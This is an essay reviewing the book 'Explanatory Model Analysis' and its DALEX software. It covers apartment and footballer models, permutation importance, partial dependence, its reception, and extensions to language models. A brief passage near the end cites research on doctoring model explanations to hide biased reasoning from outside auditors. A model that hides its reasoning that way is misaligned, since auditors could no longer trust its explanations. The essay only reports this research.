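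For the forest's predictions of apartment prices, the accumulated local and partial-dependence profiles for floor area and number of rooms are parallel, while the local-dependence profiles are steeper. Biecek and Burzykowski infer that the model is additive in these two variables, but this is only weak evidence because interactions can also average out. Accumulated local profiles therefore add little to partial-dependence profiles on the book's own data, and the invented formula is a better argument for using them.

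Shuffling also creates impossible apartments, a problem Biecek and Burzykowski do not list among the drawbacks of permutation importance. Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou argued in 2021 against both permutation importance and partial dependence for this reason. They found that forcing a model to extrapolate can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated variables, and they recommend fitting at least one more model, for example without the variable in question. Refitting answers a slightly different question, since a second model may be able to do without a variable that the first uses heavily. In 2023 Christoph Molnar and colleagues proposed keeping the original model but finding subgroups where the variable depends less on the others, and shuffling or averaging only within them. A value of five rooms would then mostly be assigned to apartments large enough to have five rooms.

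### What the residuals show

According to R4DS's notes on *Residual-Diagnostics Plots*, an analyst can check a model's residuals, or errors, for very large values in individual cases and for patterns that suggest a variable is missing or in the wrong form. A good model's residuals should look like noise around zero.

The linear regression clearly fails this check. Its residuals form two separate humps, at about −200 and 400 euros, and R4DS's notes on the histogram, *Apartment-prices*, suggest that the model lacks a yes-or-no variable. Roughly, if every residual were either −200 or +400, two thirds would have to be −200 for the average to be zero. The RMSE would then be √(⅔ × 200² + ⅓ × 400²), or about 283, so the missing variable could account for nearly all of the regression's error. The U-shaped profile suggests that this variable is whether the building is very old or very new.

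The forest instead predicts prices too close to the average, so it undervalues expensive apartments and overvalues cheap ones. Each tree predicts the average price of a group of training apartments, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. R4DS's *Random Forest* says this may be less of a concern for a forest than for a linear regression. SmarterPoland.pl's *DALEX Stories* (2018) disagrees and advises against using the forest at all, because a seller who relied on it would ask too little for the best flats.

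Some of the tilt would appear in any imperfect model. In a linear regression, residuals always rise with the observed value unless the fit is perfect, so plotting the two can make a decent model look biased. The forest's shallow profile for floor area is better evidence that its predictions are too close together. For someone pricing apartments, SmarterPoland.pl's advice seems right.

The post ends with a new linear model that draws on what both earlier models got right and has a much lower error. This fulfils the book's promise that exploring two models can lead to a better third one. However, the analyst may not have needed the forest to build the new model. *Datasets and models* notes that a plot of the raw data already suggests a curved relationship between construction year and price, and plotting the regression's residuals against construction year should have revealed it too. The forest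 would be more useful where dozens of variables make such plots hard to check one by one.

### Comparing rival models

Models can perform about equally well while relying on different relationships in the same data. Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In *Summary of Dataset-level Exploration*, Biecek and Burzykowski treat the effect as a reason to compare a current model with challengers instead of just keeping the one with the best score.

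The word "important" also needs care, because construction year has no importance in one apartment model and some in another that predicts equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici address this by calculating the highest and lowest importance a variable can have among all the models of a given type that predict well. That range is more informative about the variable itself than one model's score.

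*Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration* states that results carry over to a wider population only if the data are a representative sample of it. Biecek and Burzykowski want performance measured on test data, but they allow profiles to be computed on either training or test data. They recommend investigating any large difference between the two, which may indicate data drift, a change in how the variables are distributed. Similar partial-dependence curves do not rule out overfitting, however. Both curves come from the same fitted model, so a false bump in the training curve will usually appear in the test curve.

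### The footballers

*FIFA 19* applies the whole sequence to the 5,000 most valuable players in the video game. Biecek and Burzykowski fit four models to the logarithm of each player's value, because a few players are worth far more than the rest, and convert the predictions back to euros. The random forest has the lowest RMSE, at 1.07 million euros, followed by gradient boosting with deep trees (1.49 million), gradient boosting with single-split trees (3.00 million) and a linear regression with curved terms (4.68 million). The regression does better than the single-split boosting model on a second measure that is less sensitive to a few huge errors (148,187 euros against 183,683), so its poor RMSE comes largely from a small number of players.

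These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would value new players. The R code tests the boosting model on the same players it was fitted to, and the authors write that they audited the others in a similar way. A random forest can fit its training data very closely, so its lead may shrink on other players. The Python code avoids this problem by holding out a quarter of the data for testing.

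Permutation importance ranks reactions or ball control first for the random forest and both boosting models, and goalkeeping skills first for the regression. In the raw data, players are worth most between the ages of 25 and 30, and the youngest and oldest are worth about a tenth as much. The models' partial-dependence profiles show no early rise, and predicted value falls after about age 25. Biecek and Burzykowski suggest that young players are cheap because they are less skilled, and that the models separate the effect of age from that of skill.

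This explanation is plausible, but Biecek and Burzykowski go too far when they write that using a model has removed the confounding, because a model can adjust only for the skills in the data. Age and reactions are also moderately correlated, so the profile relies partly on predictions for unlikely players, such as teenagers with the reactions of experienced professionals. The problem is worse for ball control and dribbling, which have a correlation above 0.9. The chapter still uses partial dependence for these variables and does not compare it with accumulated local profiles.

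Biecek and Burzykowski also explain the forest's prediction for a single player, the striker Robert Lewandowski. In the break-down plot, composure, volleys, long shots and stamina have the largest effects. When the effects are averaged over 25 orders, the largest are those of ball control, dribbling, reactions, short passing and positioning. So with dozens of overlapping skills, the choice of order can change the whole list. His ceteris-paribus profile for age shows that at 29 he is on the edge of a sharp drop in predicted value. The 30 players most similar to him include some of the most expensive in the game, and the forest tends to undervalue them, just as the forest trained on apartment data undervalued the best apartments.

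## The code, the book in teaching, and its reception

R and Python have many packages for fitting predictive models, and they return predictions in different ways. The R code in *Datasets and models* shows how awkward this is. To get Johnny D's chance of survival from the logistic regression, the analyst has to request "fitted" values. The random forest returns two numbers, one for death and one for survival. For gradient boosting, the analyst has to specify the number of trees (15,000), and the support vector machine returns its probabilities as a separate attribute of the result. Code that shuffled fares or drew profiles would need a special case for each model.

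### One wrapper for every model

The authors' software, DALEX for R and dalex for Python, avoids this by wrapping each model in an explainer object. The object holds the model, a table of data, the observed outcomes, a function that returns predictions in a standard form, and the predictions and residuals. Users have to supply only the model, but Biecek and Burzykowski advise in *Do-it-yourself* that they supply the data and outcomes too, because the software otherwise has to infer them from the model.

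The following code calculates and plots Henry's Shapley values, first in R:

```r
library(DALEX)
inputs <- subset(titanic_imputed, select = -survived)
outcome <- titanic_imputed$survived == "yes"
forest <- explain(titanic_rf, data = inputs, y = outcome)
henry_values <- predict_parts(forest, henry, type = "shap")
plot(henry_values)
```

and then in Python:

```python
rf_exp = dx.Explainer(titanic_rf, X, y)
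shap_henry = rf_exp.predict_parts(henry, type="shap")
shap_henry.plot()
```

The second line of the R code drops the survival column, because the data should not include the outcome. Changing "shap" to "break_down" gives a break-down plot instead. The function names follow the pyramid:

| Question | One prediction | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What is the result? | `predict` | `model_performance` |
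| Which variables matter? | `predict_parts` | `model_parts` |
| What happens as a variable changes? | `predict_profile` | `model_profile` |
| Where does the model fit badly? | `predict_diagnostics` (R only) | `model_diagnostics` |

According to the release history in R Observatory's *DALEX*, version 1.0 introduced most of these names in February 2020. It also removed older functions such as `single_prediction` and `variable_response`, so code from earlier tutorials may no longer run.

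The R and Python examples differ more in their models than in their commands. The Python forest limits its trees to three levels and gives Johnny D a 0.37 chance of survival, compared with 0.42 in R. The R logistic regression fits a curve to the effect of age and gives him a 0.77 chance. The Python version uses a straight line and a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, and gives him 0.64. Python readers therefore learn the same methods but can't check their results against the numbers in the text.

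In *XAI in Python with dalex*, Biecek (2020) describes the Python package as a rewrite from scratch by Wojciech Kretowicz and Hubert Baniecki, with the same functions as the R package. *Do-it-yourself* gives 0.2.0 as the current version, but the changelog on PyPI's *dalex* page shows that the next release, in August 2020, fixed serious bugs that had produced wrong Shapley contributions and wrong accumulated local profiles. Readers are better off installing the latest version.

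### Stored models

Refitting a random forest may not reproduce the book's results, because the method involves random draws and the fitting software changes over time. Biecek and Burzykowski therefore store their R models on GitHub and print a short command for downloading each one. The command for the Titanic forest is `archivist::aread("pbiecek/models/4e0fc")`. The characters `4e0fc` come from a hash computed from the object's exact contents, so every reader gets the same forest. In 2019, Biecek wrote on SmarterPoland.pl that he thought this was the first book to use such links.

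Even with the links, a reader needs the randomForest package to get predictions from the stored object, and the links will work only while the GitHub repository exists. Python readers have to refit the models. The code for the Python forest sets no random seed, so the forest's predictions may vary slightly from run to run.

### The packages in 2026

Both packages are still maintained. Version 2.5.4 of the R package came out in July 2026, and 17 other packages import it (Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, 2026, *DALEX*). The R package is still gaining methods, including another way of estimating Shapley values in 2025. The latest Python version, 1.8.0, came out in January 2026, but most Python releases since 2022 have only kept the package compatible with other libraries.

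The Python package has some tools that go beyond the book. One module checks whether a model treats groups of people differently. Another, added in September 2021, works with groups of related variables, which suits the book's advice to change correlated variables, such as class and fare, in one step.

The R package was downloaded about 109,000 times in the past year, according to R Observatory. The Python package has been downloaded 1.34 million times in total, including 37,000 times in one month of 2026, according to pepy.tech's *dalex* page. These figures are a poor guide to the number of users because they include downloads by automated systems that reinstall software every time they test a program. More than a quarter of recent Python downloads were of version 1.5.0, from 2022, which suggests that old projects are reinstalling the version they were built with.

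### Who teaches from the book

R4DS's book club is the clearest case of a group working through the whole book. The *Explanatory Model Analysis Book Club* site lists recorded meetings of a single cohort. Its notes cover most of the 22 chapters, but six chapters, including the one on variable importance, have only a placeholder.

Other teaching material borrows from the book or cites it, which is weaker evidence that students read it. Grala and Kurnicka's student slides on LIME borrow from it. *Tidy Modeling with R*, a textbook by Max Kuhn and Julia Silge, uses DALEX throughout its chapter *Explaining Models and Predictions* but recommends Biecek and Burzykowski's book only as further reading.

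Kuhn and Silge's example shows the ordering problem in real house prices from Ames, Iowa. Their random forest predicts the price of a duplex built in 1949. In the default order, the year of construction lowers the prediction by about 16%. In the order the software chose for a linear model, it lowers the prediction by about 21% and moves from just ahead of floor area to well ahead.

Biecek has also produced shorter texts for teaching. His web page on *Explanatory Model Analysis* links to a 52-page summary. Biecek (2023) covers one full cycle of building and testing models in ten short parts, with code in both languages and a comic strip about two characters, Beta and Bit. Much of the same material appears in *Explanation is a process* (Biecek, 2023), the slides for an afternoon tutorial for the European Association for Data Science. The tutorial was split equally between lecture, worked code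 and exercises.

The tutorial replaces the Titanic example with a model of the risk of dying from Covid-19 and is more careful about testing. Participants fit models to data on patients from spring 2020 and test them on patients from that summer. They also exclude fever, cough and hospitalisation as explanatory variables, because nobody knows these before a person is infected.

The first model in the tutorial is just a table of risks by age from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A 25-year-old's risk in the table is 0.00045, which is 15 times that of a school-age child. The table does better on the summer patients than a decision tree fitted to the spring data, but a tuned random forest does better than both. Rudin recommends starting from a readable model, and this comparison would have been a good example for the book.

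### Reviews and sensitivity analysis

At least three statistics journals reviewed the book, and the extracts that booksellers quote are all favourable. In an extract on one bookseller's page, Antony Unwin (*International Statistical Review*, 2021) called it clearly structured and well written, and found the authors "generally properly cautious" in their sections on pros and cons. Stan Lipovetsky (*Technometrics*, 2022) recommended it for courses and for practitioners. Simon French, in a one-page review (*Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series A*, 2022), thought that many doctoral students and professional statisticians should have access to it.

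These extracts and the four endorsements on the publisher's page for *Explanatory Model Analysis* are advertising, so they may leave out criticisms. One endorser, Ziv Shkedy, works at Hasselt University, as Burzykowski does. Shkedy refers to "the proposed book", so he was probably commenting on a plan or draft.

French makes the most interesting point in these extracts. He notes that the book's methods have much in common with sensitivity analysis, which scientists and engineers use to find out how the inputs of a complicated calculation, such as a flood simulation, affect its output. A ceteris-paribus profile is what that field calls a one-at-a-time analysis. A standard measure for a whole set of cases is the Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that one input explains by itself:

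*S*(*j*) = Var(E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ⱼ]) / Var(*f*(*X*)).

If both variables in the model *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, from the chapter on oscillations, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the variance of *f* is 7/144. Each variable explains 3/144 by itself, so each has an index of 3/7, or 43%. The remaining 14% comes from the interaction. None of the book's main dataset-level methods measures interactions separately, so an analyst who suspects that they matter may find this one useful. However, the simple division into shares works only if the inputs are independent, unlike class and fare on the Titanic.

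Permutation importance differs somewhat from a Sobol index, because it measures how much a variable helps the model predict real outcomes. A Sobol index is calculated without those outcomes and would be just as high for a variable that the model uses badly. Still, the similarity French describes weakens the publisher's claim that a lack of tools for exploring models is the bottleneck in predictive modelling, because another field already had some of these tools. Part of what the book does is bring them to people who fit models to data.

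### A grammar of explanations

Biecek and Burzykowski advise analysts to combine methods but largely let them choose the order. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) try to formalise the process. They add a third column to the pyramid, for plots of the raw data, and write rules for which explanation can follow which. For example, after seeing attributions for one case, the analyst can pick a variable and look at its ceteris-paribus profile, compare the attributions with the variables' importance across the dataset, or stop.

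Their example uses FIFA 20 data and returns to the effect of Cristiano Ronaldo's age. The new column adds a histogram, which shows that the great majority of players are younger than he is, so the model may be unreliable at his age. The R package modelStudio puts all these plots in one interactive web page. The rules list the allowed steps, but an analyst still has to work out which is worth taking.

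To test whether several explanations are better than one, Baniecki and colleagues ran a study with 30 participants, mostly students of data science. The model was a random forest that predicts which Covid-19 patients in a Polish hospital will develop acute kidney injury. Each participant judged whether its predictions were right for 12 patients, and the researchers chose the patients so that six predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants answered three times:

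1. after seeing a break-down plot;
2. after also seeing a ceteris-paribus profile for the variable with the largest contribution;
3. after also seeing Shapley values and a second profile.

| | Break-down plot | Plus one profile | Plus Shapley values and second profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points from the first answer to the last, and the rise was significant in both of the researchers' statistical tests. Part of the rise came from a drop in "I don't know" answers, which counted as wrong, from 12.8% to 5.2%. Among yes-or-no answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%.

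Baniecki and colleagues conclude that combining explanations improves both performance and confidence. The results support a narrower conclusion, because nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the first profile. The Shapley values and second profile raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, but they raised the share of "definitely" answers by almost 6 points. For one patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% with the first profile and then fell to 33%. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many explanations.

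The design also favours the full set of plots. No control group looked at the break-down plot three times, so some of the improvement may come from having longer to think. The researchers picked the 12 patients on whom three experts agreed most after seeing all the explanations, which leaves out patients for whom the full set is confusing. Half the predictions in the study were wrong, so someone who always trusted the forest would score 50%, compared with about 90% on ordinary patients. The study therefore can't show that explanations would improve decisions in a hospital. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fixed questionnaire, so nobody tried the interactive page, and say they would like to repeat the study with doctors.

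*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) cites other evidence that explanations can make people too confident. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and trusted their models too much as a result.

### From tables to language models

*Model Science* extends the book's programme to foundation models, large models that underlie many applications. Biecek and Samek argue that data science usually fits many models to one dataset, whereas "model science" would study one model with many datasets. They divide the work into verification, explanation, control (changing how the model behaves) and user interfaces. The book already covers much of verification and explanation for tabular data, and the interactive grammar belongs under interfaces, but control is new to the programme.

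The paper presents no experiments of its own. Its most practical idea is a scale for how hard someone has tested a model:

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training data | The book's Titanic models |
| 2 | Separate but similar data | The apartments |
| 3 | Data from another time, place or device | The Covid-19 tutorial |
| 4 | A search for failures from outside | A driver who misstates their mileage to get cheaper insurance |
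| 5 | A search for failures with full access to the model | An attacker with a downloaded copy of Llama 2 |

The first three examples are not in the paper, but they fit its definitions. None of the book's main examples goes beyond level 2. The higher levels matter for explanations as well as predictions. Biecek and Samek cite a survey of ways to doctor explanations, for instance by changing the training data to hide biased reasoning. Doctored explanations are a problem for outside auditors, because the organisation under audit may want to hide something.

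The book's methods require a fixed list of variables, which language models do not take, so there is no column to shuffle. Language models also return text, so there is no obvious average prediction. KDnuggets' *Explainable and Reproducible Machine Learning Model Development with DALEX and Neptune* (2020) promised that DALEX would support text and images, but the Python changelog up to January 2026 lists no explanation methods for either.

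For these models, Biecek and Samek turn largely to methods that examine a model's internals. The book deliberately leaves such methods out. They led, for example, to the discovery of "successor heads", components in several language models that move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. These methods can reveal how a model produces an answer, which inputs and outputs alone can't do. But they require access to the model's internals, which many companies don't give outsiders.

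The what-if question carries over to language models. Biecek and Samek describe a 2024 study in which researchers gave GPT-4 pairs of clinical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race. In 37% of the pairs, the model suggested different diagnoses or treatments. This is in effect a ceteris-paribus comparison, although a person has to decide what counts as a different answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the same test would work on them.

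The rest of the book's methods could apply if someone used a language model to turn a fixed form into a score, such as a patient's risk, but the number of queries might be a problem. With the software's default of 1,000 cases and 10 shuffles, permutation importance for seven variables would take about 70,000 queries, and more if the model gave different answers to the same form.
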